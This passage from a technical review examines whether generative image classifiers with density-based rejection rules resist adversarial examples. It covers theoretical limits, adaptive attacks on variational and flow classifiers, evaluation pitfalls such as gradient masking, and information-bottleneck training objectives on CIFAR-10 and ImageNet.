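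Fetaya and colleagues object that the spheres do not settle the question for generative classifiers. Moving along a sphere leaves the true density unchanged, but a model might still lower its own density at the new point if it gave the correct class a low density there without raising that of the other class. A threshold would then catch the attack. The two spheres also do not overlap, so a model that gives one class any density on the other's sphere has an infinite KL(q‖p). The example therefore cannot show what happens when both divergences are small. In the ball, both classes are present, which keeps both divergences finite.

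Errors in the ball are also far easier to reach than errors in a cap, a slice cut off by a plane. If the same one in 10,000 class 0 inputs lay in a cap, a step of 0.01 would bring only about 0.08% of the class within reach of the errors, whereas the ball is within reach of the entire class. The bound for spheres describes the best arrangement of errors that any classifier could have, and the counterexample shows that the divergences still permit a very bad one.

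Neither example establishes much about photographs. Gilmer and colleagues found a region that contains 1% of MNIST digits but is, on average, 6.59 away from the other digits. For an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to errors was only 1.3. So the geometry of the digits alone does not force errors to be that close.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, asked how much robustness is possible on more realistic images. They assume that a conditional generator produces the data by turning a Gaussian code into an image of the requested class. They also assume that, for nearly all codes, a small change to the code moves the image by at most L times as much. A known inequality for Gaussians then shows how much any set of errors must expand. If a classifier mislabels a fraction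 α of every class, an attacker who can change an image by an L2 distance s can make it fail on at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + s/L)

of images, apart from a small correction for the few codes where the assumption fails. If s/L were 1, no classifier with a 5% error rate could be more than about 75% accurate under attack.

For real generators, s/L was much smaller. Zhang and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator, to make 32×32-pixel images of ten ImageNet classes, and estimated L at 10 to 15. If L is 15, a change of 2 in the image corresponds to a change of only about 0.13 in the code. The table compares the resulting limits with the accuracy of the best classifier trained to resist attacks.

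| Generated images | Size of change (L2) | Best accuracy achieved under attack | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| Digits | 3 | 58.9% | 97.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 1 | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 3 | 27.8% | 80.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the theorems that make adversarial examples inevitable do not apply to real image distributions. Their evidence is a little weaker than that, because the images came from a generator and an upper limit of 80% does not show that any classifier can reach it. But they estimated L by sampling, which tends to underestimate it, and a higher L would raise the limit. When they restricted an attack to images that the generator can produce, the classifiers were much more robust and came closer to the limit. Most of the errors that attackers exploit therefore seem to lie off the generator's manifold,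 where a density model might in principle detect them. The study did not test this and gave the classifiers no option to refuse an input.

### If the density is exactly right

The counterexample depends on a small error in the model. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a density threshold cannot guarantee detection even if the model is perfect, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data. The change-of-variables formula, which flows use to compute density, implies that stretching a region of space lowers the density there and squeezing raises it, although the underlying objects stay the same.

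They prove two propositions for a true density that is positive everywhere on a convex space. First, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates after which the density of each point equals its score. This change stretches only the last coordinate, by the ratio of the old density to the desired one. Second, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points, one normal and one anomalous, while leaving the overall distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, exactly the same. Both propositions apply to typicality tests as well as to simple thresholds.

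Ordinary colour values can produce the same problem. Le Lan and Dinh describe an image in which almost all pixels are one of many shades of near-black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The near-black pixels are about 1,000 times as common as the white ones but are spread over a volume of colours 1,000 times larger, so the two groups have the same density. A density test therefore rejects only the dark grey pixels, which look almost black, whereas people would pick out the white ones as anomalies.

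The argument relies on a principle Le Lan and Dinh state, that with unlimited data and capacity, whether an object is an anomaly should not depend on the coordinates that describe it. One could reasonably reject this principle and hold that pixel values are a sensible choice for photographs, but the choice of coordinates then becomes part of the detector and needs justification. The argument also assumes that the density is positive everywhere. If anomalies had a true density of exactly zero, no change of coordinates could hide them from an exact model. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere.

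A change of coordinates does not affect the label a generative classifier assigns, because the factor it introduces cancels in Bayes' rule, like the determinant of a flow, and leaves the posterior unchanged. It can change which inputs the classifier refuses under the marginal and logit rules, but not under the divergence rule, which uses only the posterior. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the ratio of two densities is also independent of the coordinates, but a test based on this ratio needs a second distribution that describes how anomalies are spread.

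### Is refusing easier than classifying?

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that, for small changes to an image, detecting an attack and labeling the attacked image correctly are equivalent tasks, apart from the computing time required and a factor of two in the size of the change. Much of the appeal of rejection rules had come from the belief that detection was easier.

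The proof starts from a classifier that can refuse to answer and is robust at distance r. This means it labels a real input correctly, and for every altered version within r it either gives the correct label or refuses. It can be converted into a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance r/2. If the original classifier accepts an input, the new one copies its label. If the original refuses, the new one searches for any accepted point within r/2 and copies that point's label.

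This works because of the triangle inequality. An attacked input lies within r/2 of the real one, which the original classifier accepts, so the search always finds an accepted point. Any such point is at most r/2 + r/2 = r from the real input, where the original classifier never gives a wrong label. Tramèr compares the argument to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

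Conversely, a classifier that is robust at distance r/2 can be turned into a detector for attacks at distance r by refusing any input that has a differently labelled point within r/2. If an attacked input at distance r from the real one has a wrong label, the point halfway between them still has the right label, so the detector refuses the attacked input. This requires a halfway point between any two inputs, which exists for the usual L2 and L∞ distances. The detector also lowers accuracy on clean inputs, because it refuses a real input whenever the classifier is not robust there.

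The constructions are not practical defences, because they require searching the neighbourhood of an image, which is infeasible for a neural network. Tramèr uses them to check published claims. They need no extra training data, and he knows of no way to gain robustness from extra computation alone, so a detector that implies an extraordinarily robust classifier deserves the same scepticism as the classifier would. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best known at the time.

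The generative classifier of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma is among those 12. Tramèr calculates that its reported results amount to at least 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ changes of 26 on the 0–255 scale, counting refusals of attacked images as successes. That implies a classifier with 80% accuracy under changes of 13, where the best known classifier reached 44%. Tramèr's main explanation for such claims is that most of the 14 evaluations did not use adaptive attacks. Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. One detector has a guaranteed accuracy of 37% under changes of 8, and the best guaranteed classifier has 39% under changes of 4.

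The theorem holds for any classifier that can refuse, but it covers only small changes to real inputs, so it does not apply to blends, which are far from both original images. It also does not show that detection is impossible, since any advance in robust classification would imply a better, though slow, detector.

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) takes computing power into account. It considers attackers who may send any batch of inputs, not only slightly altered ones, and defenders who may answer or flag them. It proves that every classification task learnable within a set budget has an attack, a defence, or both. The attack fools every defender with less than roughly the square root of the attacker's computing resources, and those defenders flag its inputs about as often as natural ones. The defence either answers correctly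 or flags noticeably, against every attacker with less than roughly the square root of the defender's resources.

The proof's numerical guarantees are weak. In one setting, the guaranteed attack causes errors on 21% of its inputs and changes the flag rate by at most 2 percentage points. The guaranteed defence either errs on at most 54% of the attacker's inputs or changes its flag rate by at least 0.1 percentage points. The proof does not show which of the two exists for a particular task, such as labelling photographs.

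## What happens when an attack targets the classifier and its rejection rule together?

None of these theorems shows how well a particular generative classifier withstands an attacker who knows its rejection rule. Researchers have tested this for two designs, the variational classifiers of Li, Bradshaw and Sharma and the flows of Fetaya and colleagues. Both withstood some attacks well, but on CIFAR-10 photographs a better attack fooled the classifier and avoided rejection every time.

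### Seven variational models

Li and colleagues built their classifiers from variational autoencoders. An image x, its label y and its code z can depend on one another in several ways, and the team trained seven versions. Four are generative:

- GBZ draws a code first, then produces the image and the label from the code alone.
- GFZ does the same but also lets the label influence the image directly.
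- GBY starts with a label, draws a code that suits it, and produces the image from the code.
- GFY does the same but uses both the code and the label to produce the image, as ABS does.

DBX and DFX are discriminative because they model only the label given the image. DFZ lies in between because it models images but computes the label directly from the image and the code. For comparison, the team added a Bayesian neural network, an ordinary classifier that switches off random units and averages several predictions.

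Two of the generative versions scored below 50% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so the team used an easier task for photographs, telling aeroplanes from frogs. On this task, the generative versions reached 89% to 92% accuracy and the others 95% to 97%. The attacks used only the 1,577 test images that every model labelled correctly.

The table shows the results of projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the classifier's error in small steps. Its L∞ budget lets each pixel change by at most 0.2 for digits and 0.1 for photographs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack does not account for the rejection rules, whose thresholds refuse 5% of clean training images. The refusal columns show the share of successful attacks that each rule caught.

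| Model | Digits: accuracy | Refused by logit rule | Refused by divergence rule | Photographs: accuracy | Refused by logit rule | Refused by divergence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ | 57.4% | 66.3% | 91.5% | 67.4% | 17.0% | 37.1% |
| GFZ | 37.7% | 77.1% | 92.1% | 21.7% | 8.2% | 44.0% |
| GBY | 35.9% | 79.3% | 92.1% | 25.7% | 12.2% | 39.1% |
| GFY | 27.4% | 92.2% | 92.5% | 25.8% | 7.8% | 39.6% |
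| DFZ | 1.0% | 57.6% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 99.7% |
| DBX | 18.3% | – | 94.0% | 0.7% | – | 78.7% |
| DFX | 0.7% | – | 89.8% | 0.0% | – | 100.0% |
| Bayesian network | 12.0% | – | 92.1% | 1.0% | – | 68.4% |

Every generative version kept more of its accuracy than every other model, on both tasks. The rejection rules worked well on digits, but on photographs the logit rule caught only 8% to 17% of the successful attacks on generative models, while rejecting images at random would catch 5%. The marginal rule did no better. The divergence rule caught more, but it worked better on the discriminative networks than on the generative ones. Li and colleagues report this weakness and suspect that the cause is the likelihood, which measures squared pixel error and suits natural images badly.

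They also ran an L2 attack, which searches for a small change that alters the predicted label. On digits, many of the successful attacks on generative models produced images that are ambiguous to people too, such as a 4 that resembles a 9. The divergence rule refused 85% to 96% of the successful attacks on these models. These attacks are easy for the rule to catch because they stop as soon as the wrong class takes the lead. The top two classes are then nearly tied, which is the pattern the rule detects. An attacker who knew about the rule could push the image further past the boundary.

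### Was the attack strong enough?

Some defences only look robust because the classifier's gradients give the attacker no useful direction, a problem called gradient masking. To check for it, Li and colleagues tried attacks that do not differentiate through the classifier, such as SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the class scores of slightly altered images. On 1,000 digits with a budget of 0.3, GBZ kept 79.0% accuracy under SPSA and 29.7% under PGD, which uses exact gradients. Because exact gradients made the attack stronger, they concluded that masking was unlikely.

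That check is weaker than it looks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, notes that randomised models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail. These classifiers are randomised, because they estimate each class score from ten random codes. Plain PGD also missed errors on at least a quarter of the digits. At a budget of 0.3, it left GBZ with 32.5% accuracy, while a variant with momentum, using the same number and size of steps, cut accuracy to 5.6%.

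### A version for all ten classes

To handle all of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained their generative classifiers on the internal features of VGG16, a standard discriminative network with 93.59% accuracy, instead of on pixels. These classifiers were about 90% accurate on clean images. Under PGD with a budget of 0.02, VGG16's accuracy fell to 0.6%, while GBZ trained on features from the network's ninth convolutional layer was 38.3% accurate. The divergence rule rejected 93% of the successful attacks on GBZ. At a budget of 0.05, GBZ's accuracy was 24.2% and the rule rejected 98% of successful attacks. At both budgets, the rule accepted a wrong label for fewer than 5% of the images.

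Much of the original argument for generative classifiers doesn't apply to this version, though, because a model of VGG16's features has no access to information that the discriminative network has discarded. If two images have the same features, the classifier and all its rejection rules must treat them alike.

### The first joint attack

Li and colleagues also designed an attack on the classifier and the rule together. It looks for an altered image x′ within the budget that minimises

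log p(y|x′) + λ · max(0, s(x′) − δ)

Here y is the true label, s is the score the rejection rule computes, and δ is the rule's threshold. The first term falls as the classifier loses confidence in the right answer. The second is zero once the rule accepts the image, and λ sets its weight. The table gives their results for GBZ on digits, with the logit rule and a budget of 0.2. The last column is the share of images the classifier got wrong multiplied by the share of those images that the rule accepted.

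| λ | Accuracy | Successful attacks refused | Images misclassified and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22.3% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8.4% |

They concluded that an attacker cannot break the classifier and the detector together, because any gain against one comes at a cost against the other. The trade-off is real, but the best of these settings still gets past both nearly four times as often as an attack that ignores the rule. An attacker could also choose λ separately for each image and do at least as well. (The paper prints identical figures for GBZ and GBY at λ = 1, so one of them may be a copying error.)

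On photographs the trade-off nearly vanished. With a budget of 0.1, adding the logit rule to the objective cut the share of refused attacks on GBY from 22.6% to 1.8%, while accuracy rose only from 28.5% to 29.2%. About 70% of the images therefore got a wrong label that the logit rule accepted, which contradicts the paper's general conclusion. For GBZ, about 38% did. Changing λ from 0.1 to 10,000 made almost no difference, and Li and colleagues conjecture that the attack kept finding the same "hole" in the model's density. The divergence rule was more robust, still refusing 42% to 45% of the attacks that targeted it. But each attack targeted only one rule, so the results do not show how well the three rules would work together.

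### Only the label term mattered

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and got past all of them. Among them was GBZ with the divergence rule, which they attacked using the original code. They tested it on digits with pixel inputs and an L∞ budget of 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 with VGG features and the usual budget of 8/255.

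The attack began with random noise, and after a few thousand tries per digit the model's accuracy fell below 50%. The noise turned out to be unimportant. Even on an unaltered digit, the model gave a wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, because ten random codes give a poor estimate of each class score. Submitting the same clean digit twenty times would give a 64% to 88% chance of at least one wrong label. Drawing more codes fixes this but makes every classification slower.

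For each class k and each random code, the score that GBZ computes is

score(k) = −(image error) − (label error) + log p(code) − log q(code)

The image error is the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. The label error is the cross-entropy between class k and the label the model decodes from the code. The last two terms compare the code's density under the prior with its density under the encoder. Tramèr and colleagues found that, of these terms, only the label error differed much between the true class and the other classes.

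They therefore ran PGD on the label error alone, averaging over 100 random codes so that the attack would not depend on a single draw. Accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. Although the attack ignored the divergence rule, the rule rejected only 20% of the attacks on digits and 10% of those on photographs. So at least 76% of the digits and 85% of the photographs got a wrong label that the rule accepted.

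GBZ's structure helps explain this. Its decoder reconstructs the image from the code without taking the class as input, so the class affects the image error only through the code the encoder produces. If the image error is nearly the same for every class, it cancels in Bayes' rule, as the determinant of a flow does. That leaves a small network that predicts the label from the code, much as a discriminative classifier would.

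Fetaya and colleagues had found the same imbalance in flows, where nearly all of an image's likelihood comes from detail that is equally probable under every class. This makes attacks easier, because an attacker can get a frog classified as an aeroplane by moving its code across a class boundary, without producing an image that the model would generate as an aeroplane. The move changes the total log-likelihood by only a few units.

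This finding may not apply to models with a separate decoder for each class, such as ABS, which relies mostly on differences in reconstruction error between classes to classify inputs. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on ABS. The attack that Chen, Xie and Zhu designed for ABS reduced its robustness but did not eliminate it.

### Borrowing another image's features

Tramèr and colleagues then tried to get past the divergence rule as well. Minimising the divergence directly was slow and did not work, but copying the internal state of a genuine image did. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, they changed each photograph until its VGG features were close to those of a clean photograph from another class. Every altered photograph was misclassified and passed the rule. Li and colleagues, with the same kind of classifier and similar budgets, had found that fewer than 5% were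 both misclassified and accepted.

The attack needs no term for the rejection rule, because anything the classifier computes from the matched features is the same as it would be for the clean photograph. This should also hold for the marginal and logit rules, which the re-evaluation did not test, because in this version of the classifier their densities are over features, not pixels.

On digits, each altered image succeeded about 90% of the time. The remaining failures seem to come from the classifier's randomness, since it also misclassifies up to 10% of clean digits. When Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random codes, the attack succeeded on every digit, and accuracy on clean digits did not change. At the same budget of 0.3, the adversarially trained network in the comparison by Schott and colleagues still labelled 88% of digits correctly without rejecting any. Generative classifiers therefore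 aren't always robust on digits, even though ABS does well on them under L2 attacks.

### Attacks on flows, with and without gradients

Fetaya and colleagues attacked their flows in two ways. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to find a small L2 change that alters the label. The boundary attack needs only the classifier's final answer. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

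Both attacks first targeted the classifier alone and were then adapted to the detector, which rejects images whose likelihood is below a threshold. The adapted gradient attack adds a penalty for images below the threshold. The adapted boundary attack treats rejection as an eleventh class, "non-image", and tries to reach one particular wrong class. Because the flow rejects random noise, this attack starts from a real image of the target class that the flow accepts.

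An attack counted as a success only if it changed the image by an L2 distance of at most 1.5 for digits or 0.13 (33 out of 255) for photographs. A change of 0.13 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by about 0.6 of a step on the 0–255 scale. Each cell below gives the share of images that were misclassified and accepted, followed in parentheses by the share that were misclassified, whether accepted or rejected. The two flows are the one with the reweighted label term and the one that reserves part of the latent space for the class.

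| Attack | Target | MNIST, reweighted | MNIST, reserved space | CIFAR-10, reweighted | CIFAR-10, reserved space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | classifier | 0% (100%) | 1% (100%) | 0% (97%) | 0% (0%) |
| Gradient | classifier and detector | 17% (100%) | 14% (100%) | 6% (99%) | 3% (100%) |
| Boundary | classifier | 43% (82%) | 36% (80%) | 67% (100%) | 72% (100%) |
| Boundary | classifier and detector | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

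The 0% in parentheses for the gradient attack on CIFAR-10 looks like a misprint, since the adapted version fooled the same flow on every image.

On CIFAR-10, the adapted boundary attack got past both the classifier and the detector every time. This fits the finding that the flow accepts every blend of two photographs. If the attack starts from a photograph of a truck and moves towards a photograph of a dog, the detector accepts every blend on the way. The attack can therefore continue until the label is about to change, then search along the class boundary for a point closer to the dog. On MNIST, the flow rejects some images between the digits, so an attack that starts from a 7 and moves towards a 4 stops where the flow begins to reject the image, still far from the 4.

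The flows are still vulnerable on MNIST, even though the adapted attack had a 0% success rate. The boundary attack that ignored the detector found nearby accepted errors for 43% of digits on one flow and 36% on the other. The adapted attack could not reach these errors from its starting point, while the original attack could cross the refused region and sometimes reach them. An attacker can run both and keep whichever works, so the flows' failure rates are at least this high. At the same L2 distance, ABS still labelled 80% of digits correctly.

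### When the better-informed attack does worse

On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack used the flow's weights and included a term for the detector, yet it succeeded on only 3% to 6% of images. The boundary attack, which used only the final answers, succeeded on all of them. An attacker with gradients has strictly more information, so this result points to a fault in the gradient attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats such a result as strong evidence of gradient masking and recommends examining the images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds.

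The detector's penalty may be part of the problem here. The attack adds two objectives of very different scale, because one class's lead over another is tiny compared with the log-likelihood of a photograph. A weight that suits one stage of the search may be wrong for the next. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) avoids the weighted sum. At each step, its attack improves either the misclassification or the evasion of the detector, in a direction chosen to avoid undoing progress on the other. Nobody has reported running this attack on these flows.

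With only the gradient attack, the CIFAR-10 flows would have looked 94% to 97% safe. Fetaya and colleagues point out that the robustness Li and colleagues reported resembles these gradient results, and that Li and colleagues did not try the boundary attack. The problem also occurs outside generative models. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) re-examined seven published defences, including one detector, and judged most of the original evaluations wrong because their gradient attacks had failed.

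### What a test of a refusing classifier has to report

A detection rate means little without the rate of false refusals, which was zero for Fetaya and colleagues' MNIST flows and 21.4% for their CIFAR-10 flows. A stricter MNIST threshold might have caught many of the accepted errors while also rejecting some genuine digits. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) recommends reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false refusals, and preferably the full curve across thresholds. If one image in a thousand is an attack, a rule with 5% false refusals rejects about fifty genuine images for each attack it could catch.

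False refusals must also count against accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 flow labels 84.0% of test images correctly, and its detector accepts 78.6%, so before any attack it both accepts and correctly labels between 63% and 79% of images. Tramèr's definition of robustness counts the refusal of an unattacked image as a failure. When a paper reports only separate rates, adding the clean errors, false refusals and missed attacks gives a worst-case failure rate. For one detector in Tramèr's survey these were 5%, 20% and 19%, so its robust accuracy is at least 56%, provided the test used the strongest possible attacks.

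The attacks have to aim for a wrong label that the rule accepts, and the test should include methods with and without gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends recording whether any attack succeeded on each image, rather than comparing the average results of separate attacks. Counted that way, the adapted boundary attack's 0% success rate on MNIST adds nothing to the simpler version's 43%.

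A test should also show how accuracy falls as the budget grows. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square, so no classifier can do better than guessing. GBZ still labelled 27.2% of digits correctly under a single-step gradient attack with that budget, so the attack must have been weak.

For randomised classifiers, the attacker should also average over the random draws, and the test should include a run with the draws fixed, as Tramèr and colleagues did for digits. Adaptive attacks have also exploited the randomness of newer defences that use a diffusion model to clean an image before classifying it, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026).

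Following such a list does not guarantee that a result is correct. By 2020 nearly all papers proposing a defence tested it with an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke thirteen defences, most of which had been tested this way. They needed no new techniques, only attacks designed separately for each defence.

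## Can a different training objective make rejection work?

Fetaya and colleagues had already changed the training objective of the two CIFAR-10 flows that failed against the boundary attack. The new objective gave the label more weight, which made the flows much more accurate but did not stop them from accepting blends. Other researchers have since derived the same kind of objective from information theory, applied it to ImageNet and tested how well the resulting classifiers detect foreign and attacked images.

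### Giving the label more weight

The simplest repair, called reweighting, divides the image's log-likelihood by the number of pixel values D and adds a separate label term:

loss = −log p(x|y) / D − log p(y|x)

With equal priors, multiplying by D and applying Bayes' rule gives

D × loss = −log p(x) − (D + 1) log p(y|x) + constant

Plain training gives the label term in the loss a weight of 1, while reweighting gives it a weight of 3,073 on CIFAR-10. For a model that ignores the label, this raises the label term from 2.3 nats to about 7,100, close to the 7,500 nats for the image itself.

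This penalizes mistakes heavily but does little to separate classes that the model already tells apart. The gain from widening the right class's lead m shrinks in proportion to e^(−m). Multiplying that gain by 3,073 therefore lets the lead grow by only another ln 3,073 ≈ 8 nats, or about 12 bits, before the gain becomes negligible. The log-likelihood of an average CIFAR-10 image would have to fall by about 1,400 bits to reach the flow's rejection threshold. Reweighting can thus correct most labels while leaving an image nearly as likely under a wrong label as under the right one.

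The split prior, also from Fetaya and colleagues, takes advantage of the imbalance. A few latent dimensions hardly affect the likelihood, so a flow can reserve them for the class at little cost. The latent point z has a small part s and a large remainder n, and

p(z|y) = p(s|y) p(n|s, y)

For class i, the centre of s is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the coordinates of s work like a classifier's logits. The extra label loss applies only to these coordinates. On digits, the split prior's log-likelihood was 51 bits per image worse than with plain training, compared with 154 bits worse for reweighting, and the split prior was slightly more accurate (99.3% against 99.0%). On photographs the two were nearly equal. A likelihood threshold still applies to the sum over all dimensions, and the few that hold the class contribute only a tiny part of that sum.

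### Repairs that made no difference

Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the Gaussian was part of the problem. Its density falls so steeply that a point near the wrong centre incurs a huge penalty, which a flow can avoid by keeping all the centres close together. They replaced the Gaussians with heavier-tailed Laplace and Cauchy distributions, and also tried mixing a Gaussian with one of these around the same centre. None of the variants differed significantly from the plain Gaussian.

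They also tried a form of label smoothing, in which an image comes from the cluster of its own class with probability 1 − ε and from a random other cluster otherwise. With C classes, this limits the penalty for a confident mistake to about log((C − 1)/ε), or 6.8 nats for ten classes and ε = 0.01. Label smoothing also had little or no effect.

Fetaya and colleagues' most radical attempt was to minimize the reverse divergence, which penalizes a model for placing density where there is no data. Nobody can compute it directly for photographs, because it requires the true density. A generative adversarial network (GAN) avoids this problem by training a generator against a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. An ordinary GAN gives no likelihoods, but one that uses a flow as its generator does. They combined the likelihood and GAN losses, using several kinds of conditional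 GAN, and found the resulting models very hard to train. They never obtained a good one to test, so it remains open whether such a flow would reject blends.

### A bottleneck for a network that loses nothing

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, arrived at reweighting by a more principled route. The information bottleneck is an older objective for learning a representation Z of an input X that is useful for predicting a label Y. It minimises

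I(X, Z) − β I(Y, Z)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The network should keep what predicts the label and forget the rest, and β sets the balance.

A flow's latent point determines the image exactly, so for continuous data the mutual information I(X, Z) between image and latent point is infinite and cannot be minimised. Ardizzone and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the pixels before they enter the network, with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring brightness levels. The latent point then no longer determines the original image exactly, so the information becomes finite. The network can reduce it further by amplifying the noise relative to the image.

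Noise this small passes through the network almost linearly, so it reaches the latent space as a Gaussian whose volume depends on the Jacobian determinant. Working this out gives

I(X, Z) ≈ average of −log p(x) − D log σ + constant

where σ is the noise level and p(x) is the flow's marginal likelihood for the noisy image. The term −D log σ grows without limit as the noise shrinks, which is the original infinity reappearing. It does not depend on the network, so training can ignore it. The second piece of information, I(Y, Z), becomes the average of log p(y|x) plus a constant. The objective is then

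loss = −log p(x) − β log p(y|x)

At β = 1, the bottleneck objective is ordinary maximum likelihood for images and labels together. Ardizzone and colleagues express the weight as γ = β/D, and at γ = 1 their loss matches the reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues almost exactly (the weights are 3,072 and 3,073). So the bottleneck is more a justification for reweighting, with a parameter to adjust it, than a new loss.

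The derivation also explains why plain conditional likelihood separates classes so poorly. For an image of class y that lands at the latent point z, −log p(x|y) depends on the distance from z to its own centre μ(y) and on the determinant. The other centres do not appear in it, so nothing pushes them away. Under the bottleneck loss, a step of gradient descent moves the centre of a wrong class k in proportion to

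(β − 1) p(k|x) (μ(k) − z)

When β is above 1, this points away from the image. At β = 1, the image term attracts the centres of the wrong classes as strongly as the label term repels them, so the two cancel. The factor p(k|x) also makes the push fade once the model is confident that the image does not belong to class k.

In practice the centres still drifted apart until training became unstable, so Ardizzone and colleagues smoothed the labels by 0.05. With ten classes, the label term is then optimal when the right class has a posterior of 0.955 and each of the others 0.005. This is a gap in log posterior of 5.3 nats, or about 8 bits, for an image that takes about 16,000 bits to encode. The objective therefore discourages the large gaps that would let a threshold detect a wrong label.

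### Better probabilities, slightly worse detection

The CIFAR-10 experiments compared networks with the same number of parameters. Each foreign-image score is an AUROC averaged over four sets: CIFAR-10 images with rotated colours, the same images with faint noise, coloured line drawings of the CIFAR-10 classes, and ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels. Calibration error combines three measures of the gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. The entropy column shows how much more evenly the posterior spreads on foreign images than on CIFAR-10 images.

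| Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Calibration error | Rise in entropy | Foreign images (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image term only | – | 4.80 | – | – | 0.745 |
| Plain conditional likelihood | 38.3% | 4.81 | 12.6% | 0.03 | 0.739 |
| Both terms, γ = 1 | 89.7% | 5.25 | 1.3% | 0.38 | 0.688 |
| Label term only | 91.3% | 17.27 | 4.0% | 0.28 | 0.613 |
| Discriminative ResNet | 93.5% | – | 6.2% | 0.18 | – |

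The balanced flow has the best calibration by a wide margin, and its posterior is the most uncertain on foreign images. Both improvements are in p(y|x). Detection by likelihood was slightly worse than under plain training. The shrunken ImageNet photographs are the hardest test of detecting unfamiliar content, because their pixel statistics are nearly the same as CIFAR-10's. On these, the balanced flow scored 0.546 and the flow trained on the image term alone scored 0.558, both close to guessing.

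Ardizzone and colleagues conclude that the method nearly matches standard networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. This is fair for CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 their balanced flow reached 57.4% accuracy while a ResNet reached 70.7%, and the flow's AUROC on the shrunken photographs was 0.508. They interpolated between pairs of test images in latent space, and the resulting pictures got worse as γ rose, but they did not examine adversarial attacks or report likelihoods for pixel blends.

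### Two thresholds instead of one

These foreign-image scores come from a typicality test, which rejects an image if its likelihood is too low or too high. Its designers set the two thresholds at equal distances from the average log-likelihood of the training data. They meant the test for batches of images, which are easier to judge because the average log-likelihood of a batch varies much less than that of a single image. But a classifier has to accept or reject each image separately, and Ardizzone and colleagues applied the test that way.

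On ImageNet, Mackowiak and colleagues found that the log-likelihoods of training images were strongly skewed, so thresholds at equal distances from the average would reject many more images at one end than at the other. They instead set the thresholds so that equal numbers of training images fall beyond each one. For a false-rejection rate of 10%, the test rejects the 5% of training images with the lowest likelihoods and the 5% with the highest. The two versions gave nearly the same results.

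### ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues applied the bottleneck loss to ImageNet photographs with a flow modelled on ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network. The flow needs about twice as much computation as ResNet-50. Each class centre has 150,528 coordinates, so a thousand independent centres would need 150 million parameters. They learned independent values only for the coordinates that hold the average of each feature map, and built the others from 128 shared prototypes, which took about 19 million parameters.

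They trained one flow for each value of the label weight β. Their scale differs from Ardizzone and colleagues', so β = 1 already gives the label a heavy weight. To test detection, they damaged the validation photographs in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, each at five strengths.

| Label weight β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Damaged images (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure flow) | – | 2.59 | 0.775 |
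| 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 | 0.756 |
| 2 | 71.73% | 6.14 | 0.736 |
| 4 | 73.69% | 8.72 | 0.708 |
| 8 | 74.59% | 12.35 | 0.659 |
| 16 | 75.54% | 17.43 | 0.624 |
| 32 | 76.18% | 22.68 | 0.558 |
| Label term only | 76.27% | 47.01 | 0.442 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | – | – |

Mackowiak and colleagues report an average detection score of 0.679 for β = 1, but the 15 individual scores listed beside it average 0.756. With the corrected average, detection declines steadily as accuracy rises. The correction also weakens the case for β = 2, which they call the most robust setting, because β = 1 detects more, though it classifies less accurately.

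The scores behind these averages vary widely with the kind of damage. At β = 1 the test recognised noise, fog and reduced contrast almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 to 0.99. It did worse than guessing on snow (0.33), brightened images (0.44) and frost (0.45), because the likelihoods of these images tended to be closer to the middle of the training range than those of undamaged photographs.

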